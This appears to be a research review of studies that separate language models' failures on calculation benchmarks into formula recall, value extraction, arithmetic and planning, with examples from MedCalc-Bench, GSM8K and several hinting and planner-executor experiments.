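One problem, which Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) discusses in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, asks for a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates it in millilitres per minute:

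clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre of blood. For women, the result is 15% lower.

The patient is a 51-year-old man who weighs 49 kilograms and is 157 centimetres tall. His creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. The test expects the values from the first emergency visit or hospital admission, so the formulation is

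(140 − 51) × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 4,361 / 144 = 30.28

GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, mistook the clinic visit for an admission and used 1.0. That is one of several ways to go wrong with the right formula:

| Choice | Value used | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the test expects | Creatinine 2.0, weight 49 kg | 30.28 |
| Creatinine from the clinic visit | 1.0 | 60.57 |
| Ideal weight for his height instead of actual weight | 54.16 kg | 33.47 |
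| Creatinine in micromoles per litre, not converted | 176.8 | 0.34 |

An answer to this kind of problem has to be within 5% of the reference, so the last three are all wrong.

The choice of weight depends on a rule that the equation doesn't contain, so a useful formula has to include the conditions for applying it. For a patient of normal build, the test uses the actual or the ideal weight, whichever is lower. For heavier patients the rule is different, and *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors have not settled on one. The paper describes a slightly overweight woman who weighed 61 kilograms. Qwen2.5-7B produced the Cockcroft–Gault formula without help but put in her full weight, and answered 46.81. When it was given the full rule and the list of values, it used a lower weight and answered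 40.96, against a reference of 40.97.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench covers 55 medical calculators. Some evaluate an equation. Others add up points from a scoring table, and for these the model's answer has to match the correct one exactly. Without help, a model has to extract the right values from the patient note, recall the equation or table, and do the arithmetic.

Krohn-Grimberghe removed the second of these tasks by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt. The specification gives the formula or scoring table, defines each input and states its expected unit. A third version of the prompt also gave step-by-step guidance. It told the model to list the patient's visits in order, choose the right one, take the values from it and convert the units. The results in percent were:

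| Prompt | GLM-4.6V (1,100 problems) | GLM-4.7 (275 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9 | 36.0 |
| With the specification | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| With the specification and guidance | 82.0 | 84.0 |

The specification raised the two models' accuracy by 29.6 and 49.5 points. The guidance then raised accuracy by another 0.5 points for one model, a net gain of six answers, and lowered it by 1.5 points for the other, a net loss of four.

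Several things besides recall could have contributed to the gains:

- **Python.** Both models could run Python, though nobody told them to, and they ran in different software. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used it unprompted, which would explain why it beat its successor by 16 points on the original prompt. If a model used Python more often with one prompt than with the other, its gain includes some help with arithmetic.
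- **The rest of the prompt.** The published prompt with the specification also tells the model to write down each value with its unit before answering, which the original prompt does not. The small effect of the much longer guidance suggests that such instructions matter little.
- **Versions of a formula.** Many medical formulas exist in several versions, and a model can recall a valid one that the test doesn't expect. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that newer guidelines have replaced four of the 55 formulas, although the test still rewards the old ones. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling the model which version to use.
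- **Answer keys.** Krohn-Grimberghe found over 20 errors in the test's own calculators and graded with corrected versions where they applied. In one calculator, a misspelled name had removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. The corrections make comparisons with other published scores unreliable, but they don't obviously favour one prompt over another.

The small sample for GLM-4.7 is less of a concern, because with 275 problems chance could shift each score by about 4 to 6 points, far less than the gain. The audit also has a single author, who relied heavily on language models for checking, so a similar result from a second study matters more than usual.

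### What remained, and the 94.7% estimate

When the prompt included the specification, GLM-4.6V's mistakes were mostly taking wrong values from the note and calculating imprecisely. Arithmetic errors could be small. For example, GLM-4.7, working without tools, calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. An error of less than 1% like this would make an answer wrong only in combination with other errors.

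Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 problems that GLM-4.6V had still failed with guidance to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also search the web and use tools. It solved 140 of them. Adding these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives

(902 + 140) / 1,100 = 94.7%

Of the other 58 problems, 19 had faulty answers or grading, 10 were ambiguous and 29 were probably real mistakes by the model. Counting the first two groups as correct raises the estimate to 97.4%.

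The 94.7% figure is an estimate for GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2-Thinking combined, though Krohn-Grimberghe calls it a conservative upper bound. GPT-5.2-Thinking never attempted the 902 problems that GLM-4.6V had solved. If it failed 5% of those, its own score would be about 90.6%.

The audit also attributes about 30 points of the test's difficulty to formula recall, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting values. The formula recall figure comes from changing the prompt. The arithmetic figure is the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2-Thinking, which probably also reads notes better, so part of that gap may be due to extraction.

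### Supplying the values as well

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues separated the three tasks more cleanly on the same 1,100 problems. They varied whether the model received the formula, whether it received the correct values, and whether it or Python did the arithmetic. These are the results for two Qwen2.5 models, in percent:

| Formula | Values | Arithmetic | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | From the note | Model | 19.6 | 28.7 |
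| From memory | Supplied | Model | 29.2 | 49.8 |
| Supplied | Supplied | Model | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Supplied | Supplied | Python | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| From memory | From the note | Python | 28.0 | 44.7 |

Once the models had the right values, giving them the formula added 43 points for the smaller model and 34 for the larger one. Adding Python after that gained only 3 and 7 points, respectively, and the 3-point gain could be chance. When the models had Python but neither the formula nor the values, they still failed more than half the problems. This supports the audit's main finding that recall is the largest obstacle in this test, at least for models of this size from 2024.

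The table is a less reliable measure of how much the values matter. In the first row, the models received only the first 120 words of each note, so some of the values may have been missing. Supplying the values before the formula also makes the values look less important, because a correct value helps little when the model lacks the formula.

A formula helps less when the model can't do the calculation. Mistral-7B also received the values, and the formula raised its accuracy from 21.2% to 39.1%. When it had to write a program, it scored only 31.4%, because many of its programs failed to run.

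Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also examined what went wrong when the Qwen models had everything they needed and their programs ran. One annotator classified 60 wrong answers from each:

| Error | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or unit | 46 | 32 |
| Wrong branch of a rule or scoring table | 9 | 24 |
| Formula copied into code incorrectly | 5 | 4 |

Typically, a model converted a value that was already in the right unit, or used the row next to the correct one in a scoring table. Most of these failures are better described as formulation errors, because Python did the arithmetic, though the researchers attribute them to poor "arithmetic hygiene". The models made these errors even though they had been given the formula and the values.

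Writing down a complete formula can be difficult. The researchers found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had been giving to the models were wrong or incomplete, and 10 of those could not produce the expected answer. They corrected the texts and reran the tests.

### Leaving only the extraction to the model

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model that reads the note doesn't have to supply the formula or do the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 first writes a program for each of the 55 calculators, based on descriptions it finds online. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for this purpose then extracts the values from the note, and the program calculates the answer.

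The system answered 86.73% of the problems correctly. The same small model reached about 69.5% when Zhong and colleagues trained it to answer on its own. The 17-point difference reflects more than the formula and the arithmetic, because the extracting model also received a precise list of the values to find and three worked examples for each calculator. GPT-5.5 had also corrected each program against eight training problems with known answers, which would have taught it some of the test's conventions.

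The extracted values matched the reference 97.47% of the time, but each calculator needs about six values on average. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9747⁶, or about 86%, which is close to the system's actual accuracy. Extraction errors alone could therefore account for nearly all of its failures, though some wrong values wouldn't change the answer. Zhong and colleagues report that the remaining failures came mainly from interpreting the notes and from the test's particular rules about the form of the answer.

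### Taking formulas out of textbook problems

On AtmosCoder-Bench, where the best model scores over 97%, Ran and colleagues measured the effect of formulas by removing them. In 169 of the 436 problems, the textbook had stated a formula or constant that a solver could be expected to know. Four models attempted these problems in both versions, with Python doing the arithmetic. Their accuracy in percent was:

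| Model | With formulas and constants | Without | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 95.1 | 89.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 97.2 | 88.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 87.6 | 69.0 | 18.5 |

The models rank clearly from strongest to weakest only when the formulas are not supplied. With the formulas, DeepSeek-V4-flash did slightly better than the larger DeepSeek-V4-pro. Much of the gap between strong and weak models on these problems therefore came from recalling the formulas. GPT-5.5's drop without them is small enough to be chance. Counting a problem as solved if most of the three attempts were correct, GPT-5.5 solved four problems only with the formulas and two only without them. For Qwen-3.5-9B, those counts were 37 and four.

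Supplying the formulas removed a large share of failures even for the stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-flash failed 12% of the problems without the formulas and less than 3% with them. For the other three models, the formulas removed roughly 45% to 60% of the failures. The absolute gain is small for a strong model mainly because it fails few problems even without the formulas.

Ran and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in all four models because they wanted to measure what a model can recall rather than what it can work out through longer reasoning. A reasoning model may be able to derive a forgotten formula from more basic ones, or test a partly recalled one by checking its units. The losses could therefore be smaller with reasoning switched on, which is how people would normally use these models on hard problems.

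The selection of problems may also make the losses look smaller than they would be elsewhere. Ran and colleagues removed a formula only if a strong model could still solve the problem without it, so formulas too obscure for any of their models to recall would have stayed in the text.

Another of their problems shows what can go wrong after correct recall. The model has to find the typical speed of rising air in a layer 1 kilometre deep at a temperature of 298 kelvin. The formula is

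*w* = (*g* *z* *F* / *T*)^(1/3)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *z* is the depth of the layer, *T* is the temperature, and *F* is the flow of heat at the ground. In the problem, the heat flow averages 0.67 over the whole layer and decreases steadily to zero at the top. The flow at the ground is therefore twice the average, 1.34, which gives a speed of 3.53 metres per second. In 6 of 27 attempts, the models used 0.67 as *F* and got 2.80. Printing the formula in the question would not have prevented this error unless the question also explained what *F* means.

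### A calculator against a formula sheet

The studies so far mostly measure one kind of help at a time. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) directly compared help with arithmetic and help with recall. Its 420 problems come from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight (above about five times the speed of sound) and concern the heating and pressure that a vehicle's heat shield must withstand. In one condition, Python evaluated every expression the model wrote. In another, the model received a page of the 20 formulas the problems use most often.

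Zheng and colleagues report the share of exact answers (within 1% of the reference) and a quality score out of 100, for which Gemini 3 Pro judged eight aspects of each solution:

| Model | Help | Exact answers | Gain in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 52.4% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | 57.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | 54.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 33.3% | – |
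| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | 38.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | 40.5% | 5.0 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing the right formula is the main difficulty and arithmetic a minor one. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-5.2 gave more exact answers with the calculator than with the formula sheet. The comparison may also have used only a tenth of the test, since all six shares of exact answers correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 42. If so, the calculator added two exact answers for each model, while the formula sheet added one for GPT-5.2 and three for Claude.

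The quality score is also inconclusive. The choice of formula makes up 20% of the score, and the sheet raised Claude's mark for that choice by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 2, which accounts for about 1.2 of the 5.0 points gained. The rest must have come from other aspects, such as units, stated assumptions or presentation.

A model given a sheet of 20 formulas also has to choose the one that applies. One task was to prove that, at very high speeds, the pressure on a vehicle (relative to that of the oncoming air) no longer depends on the vehicle's exact speed. GPT-5.2 reached this conclusion using a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds, so the judge gave it no marks for its choice of formula.

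To help with that choice, Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 847 equations, each with the conditions under which it holds, and a search system that selects the ones that fit the problem. The quality score rose by 2.4 points for GPT-5.2, 7.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.6 for MiniMax-M2.5, the weakest of the six models they tried. Some of the equations came from the same textbook as the problems, so the gains would probably be smaller in a field without such a closely matched collection. MiniMax-M2.5 still scored only 28.7 out of 100 with the equations. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining shortfall across the models to misread values and arithmetic errors, which the search system was not designed to fix.

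## How much does it help to supply the first step or the sub-questions?

A correct first step helps small models considerably on school problems, but most of their failures remain. When GPT-4 wrote the first step, the accuracy of six small models on GSM8K rose by 3 to 24 percentage points. For most of the models, the gain is about what we would expect from having one fewer step to get right, so the first step may not matter more than the others. Supplying the answers to sub-questions shows how far into a problem a model needs help, but not whether it failed to set up a step or to carry it out.

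### What different hints test

The lamp problem shows why the form of a hint matters. The correct profit is 165 pounds. One solver takes the 10% discount on the last 10 lamps off the marked-up price and answers 219, while another miscalculates the gain on the first 30 as 160 instead of 180 and answers 145. If each solver repeats its mistake whenever it does that step itself, hints have these effects:

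| Hint | Answer of the solver that misreads the discount | Answer of the solver that miscalculates |
|---|---|---|
| What is the gain on the 30 lamps? | 219 | 145 |
| Start with 30 × 15 × 0.4 | 219 | 145 |
| The gain on the 30 lamps is 180 pounds | 219 | 165 |
| The 10% comes off the cost of 15 pounds | 165 | 145 |
| The loss on the other 10 lamps is 15 pounds | 165 | 145 |
| The profit is 30 × 15 × 0.4 − 10 × 15 × 0.1 | 165 | 145 |

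The sub-question supplies part of the plan, and the expression 30 × 15 × 0.4 supplies part of the formulation. Only the complete expression for the problem would leave the model with just the execution. The value 180 supplies both the formulation and the execution of its step, so it would help a solver that misunderstood the markup as well as one that miscalculated the gain. When a model succeeds after receiving an intermediate value, we therefore can't tell whether it had needed help with formulation or execution.

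### A first step from a larger model

Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *First-Step Advantage*, a paper they revised in 2024, had a larger model write the first step of each solution, with at most one equation. A smaller model then continued from there. The researchers also tried a method without outside help, in which the small model began by asking itself a question about how to start. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

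| Model | No help | Own opening question | First step from GPT-4 | Expected with one step fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 7.5 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.5 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 13.6 | 19.4 | 37.9 | 26.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 46.6 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 77.0 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 84.0 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that small models can often solve a problem if they start correctly. But supplying any step of a solution removes one chance to make a mistake, and the last column estimates how much that alone would help. If a problem takes three steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, its accuracy is *p*³, and supplying a step raises it to *p*². OLMo-7B's accuracy without a supplied step is 0.136, so with one it would be about 0.265.

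Only OLMo-7B gained far more than this estimate, which suggests it was unusually bad at starting problems. The estimate is rough because GSM8K problems vary in length and difficulty. Assuming four steps instead of three lowers the expected figures by 2 to 4 points. A better test would supply a middle step instead of the first and compare the gains.

Giving the models a first step written by GPT-4 removed 11% to 32% of their failures, depending on the model. The remaining failures must have come from later steps, from a wrong first step, or from the model not using a correct one. The quality of the first step mattered, since Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.1% when the weaker LLaMA2-70B wrote it.

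### Does the first step give away the answer?

To check whether the hints revealed the answer, Jain and colleagues compared the result of the first step with the final answer on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The two matched in only one problem. With Mistral-7B, the gains appeared at every problem length from two to eight steps, so they did not come only from problems that the first step had half solved.

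This check rules out copying the answer, but the first step still gives away part of the solution. In the prompt's example, Thomas trains for 5 hours a day for 30 days and continues for 12 more days. The first step is 5 × 30. A model given this step no longer has to decide where to begin, which two of the three numbers to use or which operation to apply, so part of the formulation and planning is already done. If the larger model also writes the result, 150, it does some of the execution too.

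On SVAMP's one-step problems, a single equation can be the whole setup. The leakage check did not cover these problems. With GPT-4's help, OLMo-7B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 18.6% to 49.9%. It still failed about half of the problems, possibly because it miscalculated, ignored the equation or added unnecessary steps.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) controls leakage more strictly. It creates hints for hard problems by having a second model rewrite each solution so that it stops before the last step and never states the answer.

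### Asking oneself how to start

Opening questions that the models wrote themselves raised GSM8K accuracy by only 1 to 6 points. In one problem where this helped, Gene is 34, has taken four holidays a year since he was 23, and makes one quilt block for each holiday. Without the opening question, a model multiplied 4 by 34 and answered 136. When it first wrote a question about how many years Gene had been going on holiday, it calculated 11 years and got the correct answer of 44 blocks.

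The question adds no outside information, so in such cases the model could already set up the problem but did not do so reliably. The much larger gains from GPT-4's first steps could come from a better choice of where to start, from the equation itself, or from both. Having GPT-4 write only the opening question would help separate these two effects.

Jain and colleagues also had the models divide the whole problem into sub-questions, which gave lower accuracy than a single opening question with every model they compared. After reading more than 100 solutions, they concluded that each extra question added another point where errors could spread. But the models wrote these sub-questions themselves, so the result doesn't show that correct ones would lower accuracy.

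### Supplying answers to the sub-questions

A later intermediate answer can help more than an early one. *H²R* (2026) tested eight models on problems with three linked questions. Giving models the correct answer to the first question raised accuracy on the third by 5.5 points on average, and giving them the correct answer to the second raised it by 8.0. Giving them solutions to both questions helped more than either correct answer alone, even when some solutions contained errors.

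A poor start does not always lead to a wrong answer either. In an example from *HintMR* (2026), which gives small models a series of hints, the first hint was weak, but later ones still led the model to the right answer. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had made correct individual steps but left out a condition needed to choose between the possible solutions.

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, use intermediate answers to find out where a model gets stuck. Their method works as follows:

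1. A "teacher" model, gpt-oss-120b, divides a problem into steps and solves each one.
2. The teacher rewrites the problem with the answer to the first step already filled in, then with the answers to the first two steps, and so on. It never supplies the last step.
3. The teacher attempts all these versions. If it fails any of them, the researchers discard the problem, because one of the intermediate answers may be wrong.
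4. The teacher assigns each step to a skill, such as working with fractions.
5. The model under test attempts the original problem. If it fails, it attempts the rewritten versions.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. Her daily earnings take three steps to work out: 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Suppose a model fails this problem, fails again when told that Janet uses 7 eggs, but succeeds when also told that 9 are left. The smallest set of steps it must be given is then the first two, and An and colleagues call the skills those steps require the model's *bottleneck*.

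The bottleneck is the smallest set only among those that begin with the first step. In the lamp problem, the solver that misreads the discount must be given both the gain of 180 and the loss of 15, although it would have calculated the gain correctly. Its bottleneck therefore includes a step it could do. An and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the steps in order makes it harder to attribute a failure to an individual skill.

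### Which skills the models lacked

An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and Math-Hard, a set of difficult competition-style problems. The following counts are the failures that each model corrected after receiving steps of one skill only:

| Model | GSM8K: unit rates | GSM8K: extracting data | GSM8K: tracking quantities | Math-Hard: translating into algebra | Math-Hard: counting arrangements | Math-Hard: multi-step arithmetic |
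|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 22 | 16 | 41 | 20 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 | 14 | 21 | 43 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 13 | 13 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 24 | 18 | 11 | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 13 | 10 | 12 | 63 | 24 | 18 |

Translating the text into equations was the most common bottleneck on Math-Hard for all six models. This is direct evidence that small models often fail at formulation on hard problems, but it isn't decisive. Granite-3.3-8B failed 414 of the 773 problems, and translation alone accounts for only 63 of those failures (15%). In many of the others, the model needed help with several skills or with a less common one.

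On GSM8K, the main bottlenecks were using unit rates (such as multiplying a price by a quantity), extracting data from the text, and tracking a quantity as it changes. Extracting data is part of setting up the problem. The other two involve both setting up the problem and carrying out the steps, since a model can get a unit rate calculation wrong by choosing the wrong numbers or by multiplying them incorrectly.

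The order of the steps probably favours translation and extraction in these counts. Problems usually begin with these skills, so a model that fails there needs only one supported step. If a model fails at a later step that uses a different skill, it needs support for both skills and drops out of the table. Common skills also have more chances to appear than rare ones.

### How far to trust the bottlenecks

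A model given a rewritten problem gets a second attempt as well as the supplied values. To test whether the wording alone helped, An and colleagues replaced the values with placeholders in a set of date and time problems. Three models then solved only 7.6% to 14.4% of the problems they had solved with the values.

This control probably understates the effect of rewording, because the rewriting can remove numbers the solver needs. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer pays $80,000 for a house and spends $50,000 on repairs. The rewritten problem gives the total of $130,000 instead of the repair cost. If a placeholder hides that total, no solver can work out the profit.

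An and colleagues also tested the steps separately. Granite-3.3-8B solved 91% of the GSM8K problems but only 19% of the separate tasks on extracting data from a text. It could hardly solve so many word problems without finding the numbers, so the separate tasks must have been unclear or hard to grade. Testing a step inside its original problem, as STaD does, seems more informative.

Models still failed to solve some problems when given every step but the last. With this help, Llama-3.2-3B had a 59% failure rate on one group of 61 problems about time. An and colleagues suggest that such failures may come from poor planning or from difficulty with the last step. In this group, the last step was to put the answer into JSON, a structured data format, so trouble with the format or the rewritten text is a more likely cause than poor planning.

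The choice of teacher also affects the results somewhat. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced gpt-oss-120b as the teacher that divided up the time problems, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks stayed the same. Discarding problems that the teacher could not solve in every version also made Math-Hard easier. Granite-3.3-8B solved 36.6% of the original set and 46.4% of the remaining problems, so the bottlenecks may differ on the hardest problems.

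### Removing the help in stages

STaD adds help until a model succeeds. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) instead starts with most of the solution and removes parts of it. It tests nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. A typical question of this kind is where the director of a certain film was born, which requires finding out who the director is first.

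The model has to produce a diagram of the reasoning, with a sub-question at each step and links showing which steps depend on which. These were the most common errors:

| What the model received | What it had to produce | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions and their answers | Links between the steps | A missing link or a shortcut, 1% to 47% of questions |
| Sub-questions | Answers, supporting passages and links | A wrong answer with wrong support for eight models, 19% to 41% |
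| Only the original question | The whole diagram | Too few steps for five models, 21% to 39%; wrong links for three, 18% to 38% |

As models received less help, their main difficulty shifted from linking the steps to answering individual steps, and then to dividing the question into sub-questions. The design partly explains this shift, because a model given every sub-question and answer can only get the links wrong. Models also differed when they had the least help, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often citing the wrong passages, an error it made in 19% of questions.

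Dividing a question into steps became harder as the number of steps grew. When the sub-questions were not supplied, Llama-3.1-70B found 92% of the required steps in two-step questions but only 59% in four-step questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 97% and 92%.

The tasks require no equations or calculations, and answering a single step mostly means finding a fact in a passage. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at formulation or execution in mathematics. Dividing a question into sub-questions does resemble planning, though, and the result suggests that supplying the sub-questions hides a model's failures to find them. The same applies to STaD, where the teacher has already divided up the problem.

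### Early mistakes and second chances

Correcting the start of a solution would be especially valuable if models usually went wrong there. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from AIME and from AMC, an easier competition. Gemini 3 Pro judged each paragraph, and people checked its judgments. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning became invalid were in the first 30% of the text.

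That percentage is relative to the length of the whole text, and failed solutions were much longer than successful ones, mostly because the model kept writing after its mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake in paragraph 15 of a solution that should take 20, then writes until paragraph 60. The mistake comes three quarters of the way through the necessary work but only a quarter of the way through the text. So a mistake that counts as early by this measure may not be a mistake in setting up the problem.

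Zhu and colleagues then went back to the last valid paragraph before a mistake and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. The model received no new information, so in those cases it could finish the problem, but not reliably. However, fresh attempts from the beginning would also have solved some of the problems, and they do not report that comparison.

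GUARD, a system based on these findings, tries several short continuations when the model is uncertain and keeps the one the model is most certain about. It also makes the model stop reasoning and answer when the reasoning nears a length limit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GUARD raised average accuracy on eight test sets from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the forced stop, accuracy was 53.0%, so most of the gain depended on it.

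Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about first steps in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, but their main experiment supplied almost a whole solution. They took correct AIME solutions from two small reasoning models, removed the statement of the final answer and put the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly 94.8% of the time with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

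The text that Liao and colleagues call a first step is nearly a complete solution. The experiment shows that the models often accept a wrong number in an otherwise sound argument, but it doesn't show how much a wrong opening equation would hurt their performance.

### Programs that guide a small model

A hint can also be a program that leads a model through the problem. In *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models*, Biswas, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a separate Python program for each multiple-choice question. The program could calculate, store values, send a smaller model several questions and use its replies to choose an answer. The researchers tested six models on nine sets of questions covering subjects including mathematics, physics and medicine.

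Average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 66.2% with the programs. These averages exclude combinations of model and test set where the model got nothing right without help, because many of those failures were probably format problems. For example, Llama 3.2 11B scored 88.8% on elementary science questions with the programs but 0% when it answered directly, well below what random guessing would normally score.

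Format problems probably affected the remaining combinations too. When Biswas and colleagues counted only combinations where the model scored above 30% without help, the gain fell from 28.1 points to 14.1.

Even the smaller gain can't show which stage the models needed help with. The programs supplied a plan, exact arithmetic and sometimes a formulation, and they also gave the small model more attempts. The model used about seven times as many tokens with a program and answered an average of seven prompts per question. Without a program, it had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out its reasoning. Biswas and colleagues did not test the model without a program while allowing it a chain of thought or the same number of attempts.

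The programs may also have passed on solutions that Claude had already found. On 30 AIME problems in multiple-choice form, Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) went from one correct answer to 25. The answers Claude stored in the programs were correct for 29 of the 30 problems. Mistral did not see those answers, but the questions Claude wrote for it could still contain most of the solution. On physics problems, where format failures were less extreme for some models, Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.6%.

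The programs did not always help. On questions about data that change over time, they lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points for the three models that had done best without them. Biswas and colleagues suggest that splitting a question may distract a model that can already answer it directly, but they did not test this.

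## Do small and large models fail at different stages?

The smallest models gain little from being given a correct formulation of a hard problem, because they often can't carry out the remaining steps. In one model family, restoring the original mathematical wording of competition problems that had been rewritten as stories removes roughly half of the failures in models with about 4 billion parameters or more. Larger models make fewer errors in both setup and execution, with little sign that failures shift from one stage to the other as size increases. The strongest models of late 2026 fail so few simple text problems that their errors in reading images are often easier to find.

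### One model plans and another solves

Researchers can compare stages by giving them to different models and changing one model at a time. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all nine planner-executor pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on MATH problems. The planner lists subtasks and notes which earlier ones each depends on. The executor then works through the subtasks one at a time, given the original problem and the earlier results.

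Accuracy rose with the size of either model, but much more steeply with the size of the executor. A larger executor accounted for most of the gain from enlarging both models.

The planner may not have been able to help much on these problems. When GPT-4o-mini filled both roles, this method solved 48.0% of them, compared with 50.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. The ordinary 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models also often failed to write their plans in the required format, which is a different weakness from choosing bad steps.

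The executor also does most of the formulation, because the plan contains no equations. For the lamp problem, a planner might write "find the gain on the 30 lamps". The executor would still have to work out that the markup applies to the cost, write 30 × 15 × 0.4 and evaluate it. The result therefore shows that the outline matters less than everything after it, but it doesn't show that formulation matters less than calculation.

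An older experiment has the same limitation. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, had one model break a problem into at most three sub-questions, without answers, and another model solve it with their help. They used GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an early open model with 13 billion parameters. They also tried *distilling* each skill, which means training the small model to imitate the large one's output. The results on GSM8K, in percent, were:

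| Who writes the sub-questions | Who solves the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna, trained to write sub-questions | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 |

Scores fell by 2 points when Vicuna replaced GPT-3.5 in writing the sub-questions, and by 37 points when it replaced GPT-3.5 in solving the problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that decomposition is easier to distil than solving. Training brought Vicuna level with GPT-3.5 at decomposition, but it had been only 2 points behind. Training improved its solving far more, by 21 points, but still left it 16 points behind GPT-3.5.

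One of their problems shows how much the solver has to do. Mark edits 1,000 sentences a week, half for each of two publishers. One pays 5 cents a sentence and the other pays twice as much. GPT-3.5's sub-questions ask how many sentences Mark edits for each publisher and what the second one pays per sentence. The solver has to find the answers, 500 sentences for each publisher and 10 cents a sentence, then set up and evaluate 500 × 5 + 500 × 10 = 7,500 cents.

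Writing sub-questions also transferred better than solving them. After training on questions about text passages, Vicuna still wrote sub-questions that let GPT-3.5 solve 63.2% of GSM8K. A Vicuna solver trained on the same passages scored only 11.3%, down from 28.1% without that training. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving is harder to compress into a small model because it requires more knowledge. That may be true of general questions, but GSM8K requires little knowledge beyond school arithmetic.

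*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) also found that a small model often fails even with a good plan. The model was LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, which fills in a passage gradually instead of writing one token after another. An ordinary language model supplied the plans. In 100 of 169 failures on GSM8K (59%), the plan was right but the mathematics was wrong. In 27 (16%), the plan misled the model.

Small models show the opposite pattern in visual reasoning. In *V-REX* (2025), they were much better at following a given chain of questions about an image than at planning one, while large models did both about equally well. Following a chain means answering questions about what the image shows, which may be easier for a small model than doing a calculation. The weaker stage in small models therefore depends partly on what carrying out the steps involves.

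### How much the original wording helps at each size

ContextMATH allows a more direct test of formulation, because each story has an original version that states the mathematics outright. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions is roughly the gain from a supplied formulation. Cao and colleagues do not report this gain by size, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published scores. They average AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and both kinds of story. For Qwen3-4B:

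original wording: (70.4 + 64.2) / 2 = 67.3

stories: (52.5 + 34.6 + 39.6 + 33.8) / 4 = 40.1

gain: 67.3 − 40.1 = 27.2 points

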